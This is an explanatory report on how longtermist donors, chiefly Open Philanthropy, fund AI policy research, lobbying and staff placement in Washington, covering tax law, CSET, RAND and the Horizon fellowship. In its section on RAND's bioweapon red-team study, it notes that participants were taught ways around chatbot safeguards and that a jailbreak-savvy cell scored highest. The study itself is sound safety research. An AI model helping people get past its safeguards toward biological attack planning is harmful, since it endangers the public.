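# Research, advocacy and staff placement in longtermist-funded AI policy in Washington

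## The funder, its motives and the legal rules on lobbying

Since 2019 a small number of donors have paid for much of the work in Washington on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Many of them subscribe to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. The largest donor is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization in San Francisco that was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It funded the launch of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, AI research at the RAND Corporation, and fellows in Congress and federal agencies. Groups that lobby for AI laws mostly appeared after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and they relied more on other donors.

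### Who pays, and by what route

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former newspaper reporter, launched the foundation Good Ventures in 2011, according to a profile in its *Recent press about our work*. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). By the time it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion across all causes. Coefficient Giving (2025) said it changed its name because it wanted to serve more donors. People other than Moskovitz and Tuna supplied over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), published by the news site Semafor, reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on AI risk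 by October 2023.

Open Philanthropy mostly recommends grants that another entity pays, so the phrase "an Open Philanthropy grant" is slightly misleading. A program officer investigates a possible recipient and writes a recommendation. Under the arrangements described in Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, recommendations usually went to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. A donor-advised fund is an account inside a public charity, which receives donors' money and pays it out on their advice. Some grants came from Good Ventures, from Open Philanthropy's own charity or from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a separate body that may lobby. Good Ventures had no employees and relied largely on Open Philanthropy's staff, while Moskovitz and Tuna sat on both of Open Philanthropy's boards. The legal payer varied from grant to grant, but the same people evaluated the grants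 and supplied most of the money.

The current arrangement is similar. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists a public charity, donor-advised funds, an Action Fund and the Good Ventures Foundation among the entities that award grants, with Tuna now chairing the boards. Which entity pays matters because the tax rules on lobbying differ for foundations, charities and action funds.

Four other funders appear repeatedly in this field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly the money of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Future of Life Institute makes grants and also campaigns in its own name. Most of its money came from a 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from many individuals and makes mostly small grants. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give, and received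 early operating support from Open Philanthropy.

### From the long-run future to Washington

Open Philanthropy began working on AI in 2015. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, its leaders Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen recall that in 2016 it put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, an estimate they regard as almost conservative in hindsight. Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" to mean AI with an impact at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The definition does not specify the kind of system or require it to match people at everything.

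If a technology on that scale arrived and went badly, it might kill or permanently disempower humanity, and the loss would include everyone who would otherwise have lived later. Somebody who gives those future people substantial weight will pay a lot for a small reduction in the probability. In 2015 few other philanthropists were funding this work, so an extra dollar looked likely to achieve more than it would in a field with many funders. One can doubt the probability, the claim that a catastrophe could be permanent, or the weight given to people who do not exist yet, or accept all of these and still doubt that anyone in 2015 knew what would help. Matsakis argued that lawmakers need viewpoints from outside this circle and that there are good reasons not to put such scenarios at the center of AI policy.

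Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance program, opened his 2020 essay *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* with a precedent for spending money on government. In 1991 the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Ash Carter, then at Harvard, and his co-authors presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Carter then stayed behind with three Senate aides and drafted what became the Nunn-Lugar Act, which by 2013 had paid for the dismantling or elimination of more than 7,600 warheads. Muehlhauser said he was not comparing AI to loose nuclear weapons. The example shows only that a modest, well-timed foundation grant can lead to a large federal program. Because it is a single success chosen in hindsight, it is little evidence of how often such grants work.

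Muehlhauser did not argue at length for Washington over other capitals. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, which Open Philanthropy also funds, gives an obvious reason to focus there: the US government may be the single most important actor in how AI develops. It can restrict exports of advanced chips, it buys AI for its military, and its laws bind most of the leading companies.

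The essay's list of 37 grants that bore at least partly on AI governance shows the move toward Washington. The only 2015 grant went to the Future of Life Institute, and the 2016 recipients include a small forecasting group and an economist at George Mason University. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defense think tank, became the first Washington think tank on the list in 2017, followed by the Wilson Center in 2018 and CSET in 2019. Seventeen of the grants date from 2020, including awards to CNAS, RAND, the Wilson Center, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the consultancy WestExec. Berger and Oehlsen attribute the early preference for institutions and training to uncertainty about which policies would help at all. Muehlhauser calls the worst form of this "sign uncertainty", which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm.

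### Research, advocacy and placement

*Policy research* here means analysis and advice for officials, without a request that they vote for or against a particular bill. A study of how many AI chips reach China is policy research, and so is a briefing for committee staff on the study's findings.

*Advocacy* is work meant to persuade decision-makers to adopt a policy. It includes *direct lobbying*, which means asking legislators or their staff to support or oppose specific legislation. An open letter, an opinion poll released to the press, or a meeting with a Commerce Department official about export rules can be advocacy without being direct lobbying.

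*Placement* means putting a person to work in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank, usually with an outside funder paying the salary. It supplies staff, whereas research produces documents and advocacy produces campaigns.

Think tanks and advocacy organizations overlap in practice. 80,000 Hours notes that think tanks also push for their ideas, build trust with officials and send their alumni into government, and that some nonprofits fit neither label. Advocacy organizations differ most clearly in how much of their effort goes into lobbying, the only one of these activities that federal tax law measures.

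### What the tax law allows

Most of the organizations in this field are 501(c)(3)s, named for a section of the tax code: charities that pay no income tax and whose donors can deduct their gifts. In exchange, lobbying may not make up a "substantial part" of what they do. The Internal Revenue Service, or IRS, counts as lobbying any contact with legislators or their staff to propose, support or oppose legislation, and any appeal to the public to make such contact. Legislation covers Congress, state legislatures and local councils. It does not cover actions by executive agencies, so a charity may press the Commerce Department for tighter chip controls without touching this limit. (The separate Lobbying Disclosure Act, which governs who registers as a lobbyist, defines the term differently, and Political Law Briefing (2026) warns charities that they have to comply with both.)

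"Substantial" is vague. The IRS looks at all the circumstances, including the hours of paid staff and volunteers as well as the money, and a charity that goes too far can lose its exemption. Public charities can choose a clearer test based on spending. Under the scale in the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, a charity may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its exempt-purpose spending and a smaller share of each further step, down to 5%, up to a total of $1 million. A think tank that spends $5 million a year may put $400,000 into lobbying, made up of $225,000 for the first $1.5 million and 5% of the remaining $3.5 million. At most a quarter of the allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to act on a bill. A charity that exceeds its limit in one year owes a 25% tax on the excess. It loses its exemption if its lobbying spending averages more than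 150% of the limit over four years, according to the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025).

These rules allow a meaningful amount of lobbying, so a research center that never lobbies is following its own or its funders' preference at least as much as the law.

A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, has no such limit. Lobbying may be its "sole or primary activity", in the IRS's words, as long as the legislation relates to its purposes, but election campaigning cannot be its primary activity. Gifts to a 501(c)(4) are not tax-deductible, as Henning (2020) notes in *Can a social welfare 501(c)(4) nonprofit engage in political activities?* Many groups run both a charity for research and education and a sister organization for lobbying.

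Private foundations such as Good Ventures face the strictest rule. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* lists lobbying first among penalized payments. Foundations may still support charities that lobby, provided they do not earmark the grant for it. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, a foundation can give unrestricted money to a charity that has openly told it about its lobbying, and owes no tax even if the charity later spends the grant on lobbying. Project grants are capped at the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a project costs $1 million and the charity has budgeted $200,000 of that for lobbying, the IRS's *Specific project grants* lets one foundation give up to $800,000. The IRS counts oral agreements as earmarking, so a program officer could earmark a grant by saying on the phone that the money is for a particular bill.

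Grants through a donor-advised fund come from a public charity, so that charity's lobbying limit applies instead of the foundation rule. A 501(c)(4) such as the Open Philanthropy Action Fund can pay for lobbying outright.

Two exceptions are very important to think tanks. Nonpartisan analysis does not count as lobbying, even when it reaches a firm conclusion about a bill, if it presents the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. Technical advice does not count either if a legislative committee requested it in writing. According to the IRS's page on technical advice, the request must be made in the committee's name, not one member's, and the answer must be available to every committee member.

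### Three cases

Suppose a think tank publishes a study of how Congress might oversee the most advanced AI models, discussing licensing (a rule that companies need government permission to develop such systems), compulsory testing and doing nothing. If the study backs none of these, it takes no view on specific legislation and is unlikely to count as lobbying. If it endorses licensing, the think tank needs the exception for nonpartisan analysis, because the IRS counts a specific proposal that an organization supports as legislation even if nobody has introduced a bill. In an IRS example, a project on the dangers of pesticides fails to qualify because it favors pending bans and leaves out the other side. The report must also be broadly disseminated. Bolder Advocacy's *Nonpartisan Analysis Fact Sheet* (2018) advises that a report mailed to every legislator meets this test, while one sent only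 to a single party's members does not. A balanced, widely distributed report can therefore recommend licensing without counting as lobbying, but a one-sided brief sent only to friendly offices cannot.

When a report's author testifies before a Senate committee, the testimony counts as technical advice rather than lobbying if the committee requested it in writing. The Alliance for Justice, which trains nonprofits in these rules, gives the example of a foundation director who testifies for a clean indoor air bill at the written request of a committee's chair. None of the expense is lobbying. Without a written request, testimony to a legislative committee will often count as lobbying, according to the Alliance's *Lobbying Series Part 4*. The Council on Foundations' *Rules of Advocacy & Lobbying* is more cautious and tells foundations to give only broad information in response to such requests.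 A witness who wants to recommend a vote would do well to have the committee ask for recommendations in its letter.

The author then emails a Senate aide the text of a licensing bill. This is direct lobbying on any ordinary reading, because the aide works for a legislative body, the text is a specific proposal and the sender plainly favors it. The aide asked for the text over coffee, but an informal request from one office is not a committee's written request, so the email still counts. The charity is allowed to do this if it counts the author's hours and a share of overhead against its lobbying allowance, and a few days' salary is a small part of $400,000. The episode that Muehlhauser chose as an inspiration ended in something close to lobbying too, since Carter's 1991 drafting session with the Senate aides looks much like this case.

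### The main organizations

The table covers the organizations most important to AI policy in Washington. "Main funder" means the main source of money for an organization's AI work. RAND and CNAS also receive far larger sums from government and other sources.

| Organization | Founded | Kind of work | Legal form | Main funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019 | Policy research | Part of Georgetown University, a 501(c)(3) | Open Philanthropy |
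| RAND | 1948 | Policy research | 501(c)(3) | Open Philanthropy, beside federal contracts |
| CNAS | 2007 | Policy research | 501(c)(3) | Open Philanthropy, among others |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2023 | Policy research | Began under Rethink Priorities, a 501(c)(3) | Open Philanthropy, through Rethink Priorities |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 2022 | Placement | 501(c)(3) | Open Philanthropy |
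| Center for AI Safety | 2022 | Technical research and advocacy | 501(c)(3), with a 501(c)(4) Action Fund | Open Philanthropy for the charity |
| Future of Life Institute | 2014 | Advocacy and grantmaking | 501(c)(3) | Vitalik Buterin |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 2023 | Advocacy | 501(c)(4) | Eric Gastfriend, its co-founder, at the start |

Gastfriend told Matsakis in October 2023 that he was paying for everything himself. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*, an entry in a commercial directory of grantmakers, now lists his group among that fund's recipients. A directory is weaker evidence than a tax return, but if the entry is right, the division between Open Philanthropy funding research and others funding lobbying was never strict.

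Taking this money does not make an organization or its staff longtermist. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy would fund useful work "regardless of whether a given grantee has any interest in transformative AI", and most analysts at a place like RAND had careers before the grants arrived. Berger and Oehlsen say that they backed many grantees who disagreed about the risks. They point to two groups they had funded whose papers reached opposite conclusions on whether language models help people make biological weapons. That is the funder's own account, and a funder can shape a field by choosing which questions to pay for, without requiring grantees to share its beliefs. Still, even among the new groups of 2023, longtermist belief and Open Philanthropy's money did not always go together. Two of the founders whom Matsakis profiled, Gastfriend and Daniel Colson, had helped to build student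 groups for effective altruism, the movement in which longtermism took hold, but both say they started their organizations without Open Philanthropy's money. Colson's AI Policy Institute started on money from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

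## Policy research and advice: CSET and RAND

Between 2019 and 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended about $158 million for work at the research organizations CSET and RAND. CSET was founded with the first grant. RAND had advised the US government since 1948 and added the new work as one program among many.

### From a question to a hearing

According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, policymakers bring it some of its research questions, and its staff add others where they think more data would help. Many think tanks depend on project grants, each of which commits them to a particular report by a particular date, but most of CSET's early money was general support. In a 2021 CSET announcement, Dewey Murdick, then its director, said this funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables.

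In September 2025, CSET published a study of how China's commercial technology firms work with its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, on military AI. Its researchers built a dataset from the army's procurement documents and examined nearly 3,000 contract awards related to AI. They found that the army was buying from newer vendors as well as from its traditional state-owned contractors. Two CSET analysts, Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick, wrote in *Foreign Policy* that "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of drawing civilian technology into the military, had gone from aspiration to reality. The study captures only purchases recorded in documents CSET can obtain, and a contract award does not show whether the product worked or reached the troops.

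The finding matters for Washington's decision on whether American firms may sell advanced chips to Chinese companies. If commercial firms supply the army, a chip sold to a private company may end up in military use. CSET gave the report to the *Wall Street Journal* as an exclusive. In October it held a conference based partly on the report, with Representative John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, as keynote speaker. In an annual report that also appeals for support, CSET (2026) told its donors that the study had "informed congressional oversight efforts" on chip exports, but it did not name a letter, hearing or bill that came out of the study.

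Analysts give officials much of their advice in private briefings. In 2025 CSET's biotechnology team briefed congressional staff, national security agencies and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. CSET says this work directly informed the commission's final recommendations. Analysts also testify publicly before Congress. In 2025 Helen Toner, who now runs CSET, testified about trade secrets in AI development to a House Judiciary subcommittee. William Hannas, previously a China specialist at the CIA, testified to the Senate small business committee on how China acquires foreign technology.

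CSET says that it does not lobby or advocate for policies, though its authors may say which actions they think would serve security. But in 2025 three of its analysts argued in *The Hill*, a newspaper about Congress, that a proposed moratorium on state AI laws would stifle American innovation and endanger national security. The IRS counts an article like that as lobbying only if it asks readers to contact their legislators. It is still advocacy in the ordinary sense, because it is an attempt to change how lawmakers vote.

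### The bet on CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch CSET. The grant was large by the funder's standards at the time, partly because a new center needs a long commitment to get started, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant.

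Open Philanthropy expected that if AI kept improving quickly, officials would face growing pressure to act, through large funding decisions or regulation. Whether such action helped or harmed would depend on details that were hard to foresee in 2019, so Open Philanthropy wanted officials to have good advisers before the decisions arrived. It could support this without knowing the right policy, which suited it because Muehlhauser had doubts about which policies would help. The argument assumes that better-informed officials make better decisions about AI, which can fail if they use good information for a purpose the funder would regret.

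The funder's one substantive criticism of officials was that the national security community often cares too much about technological superiority. It agreed on this with *Technology Roulette*, a report that former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig wrote for CNAS. Being ahead of a rival does not prevent accidents or what Danzig calls emergent effects, which appear in a system as a whole but not in any single component. He gives the First World War as an example. With AI, Open Philanthropy was thinking of arms races, and of a country that strikes first because it fears losing its weapons if it waits.

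CSET's stated goals were to assess developments in key technologies around the world, especially in countries that interest US policymakers; to offer practical options in reports and briefings; and to prepare staff, students and faculty for important policy jobs.

Open Philanthropy also wrote down what might go wrong:

- Advice on AI might be premature, because the benefits and risks of advanced systems were still speculative and poorly understood.
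- Heavy government involvement, and regulation above all, might come too early and do harm. CSET could hasten it by drawing attention to the security side of AI, although Open Philanthropy believed that the center shared its caution.
- The case for the grant leaned on Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director. He had run the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, and Open Philanthropy thought he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible. If he left, it would have to reconsider its support.
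- Any new organization would probably meet problems that nobody had anticipated.

In the second item, Open Philanthropy named early regulation as a harm that its own grantee might cause. That was in 2019, before people in Washington came to associate Open Philanthropy with calls to regulate AI.

Matheny did leave, within about two and a half years. He still led CSET in January 2021 when, according to Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million in general support. By August he had left and Murdick was director, and that month Open Philanthropy recommended a further $38.92 million over three years. If it reconsidered its support, it decided to continue. By then it could judge CSET by its published work as well as its founder's reputation.

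CSET gave a different figure for the August grant. It announced that Open Philanthropy had increased its funding by $42 million, to a total of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, repeated the $42 million figure. The three grants that Open Philanthropy published add up to $101.92 million, or $105 million if the last one is counted as $42 million. Both totals fit "more than $100 million", so the $42 million is almost certainly the August grant and not a fourth one. The difference of about $3 million is unexplained, but CSET wrote of "agreements" in the plural, so it may be a smaller addition negotiated at the same time.

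### What CSET produced with it

By August 2021 CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports. The White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the Congressional Research Service and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had all cited its research. These citations show that officials or their staff knew of the work, but not that it changed a decision. The commission's citations are weaker evidence of outside demand than the others, because Matheny was one of its commissioners.

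CSET published a paper on the importance of AI chips a year before the pandemic's supply problems made chips front-page news. It later built the Supply Chain Explorer, a public tool showing who makes what in the chip industry. The latest update, which CSET presented to more than 150 policy experts, shows where China has made progress in manufacturing semiconductors and where the United States still has a sizable lead. Officials considering export controls need this information because if they ban the sale of a machine China can already make, American firms mainly lose customers, whereas a ban on one it cannot make may hold China back for years. Hanna Dohmen, a CSET analyst, told CNBC in November 2025 that China still lagged significantly because of American and allied controls on chipmaking equipment.

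In its work on talent, CSET also collects scattered data and puts it into a form that a staffer can use. In 2025 it launched PATHWISE, a tool that shows where the United States produces people with AI and cybersecurity skills and where employers most want them. The workforce team also briefed Congress and answered the Trump administration's formal request for information on high-skilled immigration.

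Much of this output concerns the American lead over China, which is in tension with the reasons for the founding grant. Open Philanthropy had warned that a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make accidents and arms races more likely. A study of nearly 3,000 Chinese military contracts may well strengthen that pursuit, intentionally or not. In CSET's defense, officials are more likely to listen to analysts about accidents if they already trust them on China, and a center that talked only about accidents might have had few readers at the Pentagon. I know of no measurement that would show which effect is larger.

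CSET has also worked on subjects closer to the funder's original worry. In the summer of 2025 it held a closed-door workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, a subject it described as central for AI insiders but largely absent from policy conversations. The experts disagreed strongly, and CSET identified where they unexpectedly agreed, where the disagreement was real and which data were missing.

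### Paying for CSET after 2025

The 2021 money was supposed to last through 2025, and Open Philanthropy is absent from CSET's list of donors for that year. The largest donors on the list are Craig Falls, an individual, and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, which each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and the NobleReach, Smith Richardson and Hewlett foundations each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. Apple, the defense contractor Leidos and Nvidia, whose chip sales to China CSET studies, gave smaller sums.

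Open Philanthropy may still be supporting CSET despite its absence from the 2025 list, since a list of one year's gifts may leave out money committed earlier. It is still the only donor above $10 million on CSET's cumulative list, and its three grants average about $14.6 million a year over seven years. The 2025 list reports gifts in bands too wide to show whether the new donors have replaced that amount, though the gifts total at least about $2.4 million.

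Hewlett, an early donor, has not filled the gap so far. In 2022 it renewed its support for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity with $3 million, for a total of $5 million over five years, according to CSET. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University For The Center For Security And Emerging Technology* lists a twelve-month grant of $275,000 in October 2024 for the center as a whole.

Toner replaced Murdick as CSET's executive director on September 2, 2025, at first on an interim basis, according to the center's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. She had been on CSET's founding team and had worked at Open Philanthropy before that.

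### Gifts to RAND at the chief executive's discretion

After CSET and a period in the White House, Matheny became president and chief executive of RAND, and Open Philanthropy began to fund work there. In April 2023 it gave $5.5 million, which Matheny put into a technology policy training program and a research fund, according to Open Philanthropy. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists another $10.5 million in October. A separate biosecurity gift is usually reported as $10 million in 2023, but Open Philanthropy's grant entry gives $14 million, so Open Philanthropy may have increased the gift later.

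| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training; a research fund |
| 2023 | $14 million (earlier figure $10 million) | Biosecurity research and training |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training; the research fund; RAND's graduate school; a center for China studies |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Training; the research fund |
| 2024 | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
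| August 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |
| September 2025 | $10 million over three years | Canary, a project to test AI systems |

These gifts total about $56 million, close to the size of CSET's founding grant. The last is less certain than the others because its source is Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, an aggregator's copy of the funder's entry.

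Except for the Canary gift, which went to a named project, Open Philanthropy generally left the money to Matheny's discretion. As chief executive, he decided which programs got it and could in principle have chosen others. RAND depends on government contracts, so it mostly studies what its clients commission, and in 2023 few agencies were commissioning work on catastrophic risks from AI. The discretionary gifts let Matheny start such work without a client.

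In practice Open Philanthropy knew Matheny's plans well enough to publish them beside the grant amounts, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether the donor or the chief executive chose a given topic. Giving him discretion also makes the gift depend on confidence in one person. He had been Open Philanthropy's main reason for backing CSET, and the reliance on him that it listed as a risk in 2019 continued after he changed jobs. He also sat for a time on the trust that helps choose the board of Anthropic, an AI developer.

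RAND's largest donor-funded creation was a group of researchers who work on emerging technology without waiting for a contract. It set up the Technology and Security Policy Center, to which Matheny allocated the whole August 2024 gift, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center*. On October 1, 2025, RAND merged that center with its Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). RAND says much of CAST's research is independently initiated and supported by donors. Its subjects include the security of AI systems against theft and attack, the computing power that advanced AI needs, and "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules that might endanger all other life.

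CAST also runs Canary, a joint project with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. They develop tests for dangerous capabilities that a company could run before releasing a model. Canary's main funder is the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, rather than Open Philanthropy. The Audacious Project raised about $38 million for Canary, of which about $17 million went to METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). At least part of RAND's AI work would therefore continue if Open Philanthropy withdrew its funding.

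The new centers also publish on topics other than catastrophe. One RAND team identified 66 barriers to expanding the American power grid and estimated that removing them could free 92 to 297 gigawatts by 2030, enough to meet the expected demand from AI. Another examined six ways AI might lead to war and judged each unlikely to directly set off a major one. The second finding is some evidence against the simple view that donors worried about AI pay for research that supports their worries.

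### RAND's experiment on biological attacks

The fear that AI might help people make biological weapons was the one RAND could most clearly test. Previous groups had failed to make such weapons partly because they lacked knowledge that a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, might supply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, in which RAND had a part, directed companies to test whether their most advanced systems could help produce biological or nuclear weapons. Three months later, RAND published its own experiment in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024).

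The researchers used red teams, experts who play the attacker. In their four scenarios, the attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company. For each scenario, three cells of three people planned an attack. One cell had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models, called A and B. The researchers assigned the twelve cells at random. Each cell had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per member. Ideally, it included a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone who knew language models. Everyone received a short guide to using an AI assistant, including ways around its safeguards.

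Three extra cells, each with a model, worked on a single scenario. The members of two cells had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. The third, the "black cell", knew language models very well but lacked biological or operational experience.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored each written plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws) on biological and on operational feasibility. The viability score was the geometric mean of the two:

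viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scores 9 for biology and 1 for logistics gets a 3 overall, rather than the ordinary average of 5. This is sensible because an attack fails if either the biology or the logistics fails.

Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a model and plans made without one. According to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, cells with a model scored on average 0.22 points lower than cells with the internet alone, with model A's cells 0.12 points higher and model B's 0.56 points lower. If the models made no difference, chance would produce an average gap at least as large as 0.22 points about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Some of the models' answers were troubling, but they generally repeated what anyone could find online.

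The experiment was better than most evidence at the time, which was largely anecdotes about alarming chatbot answers. But it was small, with only four cells working without a model, and the researchers thought that differences in skill and approach between cells probably mattered much more than access to a model. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a moderate benefit from the models. According to AI CERTs, the black cell received the highest score in the study, which might mean that people who know how to get past a model's safeguards gain more from it. But no comparable cell worked without a model, so the black cell's members may simply have been good planners.

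The result describes the models of summer 2023, which are now several generations old, so it does not prove that today's chatbots are harmless. Christopher Mouton and colleagues did not measure how far the models were from being useful, and they advised monitoring later ones. When the report came out, Mouton told DailyAI that future models might close the knowledge gap, even though existing ones could not.

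RAND's later work in this area suggests more reason for concern. RAND researchers and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, surveyed more than 1,100 publicly available AI tools for biology from 76 countries. These are specialized programs for scientists, not chatbots. The team analyzed 57 of the most advanced and rated 13 "red", meaning that reducing their risk was a high priority, and 15 "amber", meaning that they needed case-by-case review. According to RAND, many of the riskiest were fully open source, so attackers can get them as easily as scientists can. The ratings are expert judgments about potential misuse and do not show that these tools would help anyone plan a better attack, which is what the 2024 experiment tried to measure. Research groups have continued to disagree about chatbots, including the two Open Philanthropy grantees whose opposite conclusions Berger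 and Oehlsen mention.

### A new center or an old institution

CSET and RAND represent nearly opposite ways for a donor to get good analysis in front of officials. Starting CSET gave Open Philanthropy an organization devoted entirely to the subject. The center could hire Chinese speakers, data scientists and former intelligence officials together, without having to persuade anyone to drop older work. It cost about $102 million and depended financially on one donor. As the big grants neared their end, CSET had to look for new funding, and it now depends partly on technology companies with a stake in the policies it analyzes.

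RAND already had a reputation, long-standing government clients and security procedures that a new center would need years to acquire. A donor who supplies little of RAND's revenue can still decide whether a whole line of research exists there. RAND would survive if every AI donor left, but its AI program might not, at least in its present form. A sum that is small compared with RAND's government work can also be a large share of its gifts. When RAND set out to raise $400 million from donors, philanthropic contributions supplied only $9.9 million of its revenue, according to *How the RAND Corporation Became One of Philanthropy's Most Important Partners*. Open Philanthropy's two AI gifts in 2023 alone totaled $16 million.

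RAND's funding is harder to trace than CSET's. In 2021, a reader of a CSET report could quickly learn that Open Philanthropy was the center's main funder. A RAND report might be funded by a Pentagon contract, a foundation grant or the chief executive's discretionary fund, so readers have to check each one.

Other grantees fall between CSET and RAND. CNAS resembles RAND on a smaller scale, since Open Philanthropy has paid an established institution for particular work, such as outreach for Danzig's report. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy is new, like CSET, but it began inside an existing charity, Rethink Priorities, so it did not need a university or a founding grant as large as CSET's.

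I would give more weight to the people than to the legal form. Muehlhauser recommended both the founding grant to CSET and the first AI gifts to RAND, and Matheny led each organization when the money first arrived. So funding a new center and funding an old institution were less independent bets than they look. If Open Philanthropy had misjudged Matheny, or if he and Muehlhauser shared a blind spot about which questions mattered, the error would have affected both.

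## Placing staff in government: the fellowship programs

Open Philanthropy's main placement program grew out of a hiring problem at CSET. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI, helped launch the center and ran its research on the AI workforce. In 2019 he was also helping to recruit its staff. Many of the people he met knew the technology well but had never worked in policy, which made them risky to hire. It was often easier to teach policy people the basics of AI. He looked for programs where technical people could learn policy work and found very few, he recalled in an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

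Zwetsloot knew Open Philanthropy because it was CSET's main funder. He had never run a nonprofit and had no charity that could receive grants, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship on a trial basis, with him running it. The Technology Policy Fellowship took applications until September 2021. Open Philanthropy wanted people with an interest or expertise in the "long-term societal impacts" of AI and biotechnology, and offered them a chance to see whether policy work suited them.

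The first class of 15 started work in the summer of 2022. The placements that Open Philanthropy announced divide as follows:

| Host | AI fellows | Biosecurity fellows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Federal agencies | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Congress | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only three of the ten AI fellows worked in government that year. Lisa Einstein went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Max Katz to the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, and Julia Pan to a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee. At first, the program mostly supplied staff to think tanks, although people usually discuss it as a way into government.

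Open Philanthropy provided almost $3 million for this class, or about $200,000 per fellow. That is nearly twice the $105,000 base salary that most fellows earned a year later, so much of the money presumably went to training, benefits, second terms and program staff.

The trial was always meant to become a separate nonprofit with several donors. After one round, Zwetsloot judged that there was real demand from hosts and a real supply of candidates, and the program moved to the new Horizon Institute for Public Service, with him as executive director. Open Philanthropy gave it launch grants. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the Maurice Amado Foundation and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund were also early supporters. Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first independent year, about what Open Philanthropy had provided for the trial.

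### From application to placement

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reproduces Horizon's call for applications for the class of 2027. Candidates answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. Applications closed on August 30, 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.

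Horizon looks for knowledge of a technology, shown through a job, research, courses or serious self-study, and does not require policy experience. Candidates choose one of three tracks: executive branch, Congress or think tank. Junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' work experience and no doctorate, can go only to think tanks. Those at the next level, called fellows, usually have at least three years' experience or a doctorate. In 2026 Horizon added a senior level for people with about twelve or more years' experience, who may lead a line of work or advise senior officials.

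Training runs from January to March, part-time and online, so that fellows can keep their jobs. Fellows learn how the federal government works and how to write a memo, then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field. In the 2022 program, the training took about seven hours a week for eight weeks. Congressional fellows that year instead trained full-time in Washington for three weeks through a partner organization and had three more weeks to interview with offices.

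Fellows then have about two months to find a host. They choose which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and rehearses interviews with them. The host decides whether to accept. In the original program, anyone who found no host within the matching period had to leave. This rarely seems to happen, since Horizon now reports a matching rate of nearly 100%. Hosts have an obvious reason to accept, because they get a trained full-time worker whose salary someone else pays. The matching rate shows that offices want fellows on those terms, but not that they would pay the salaries themselves.

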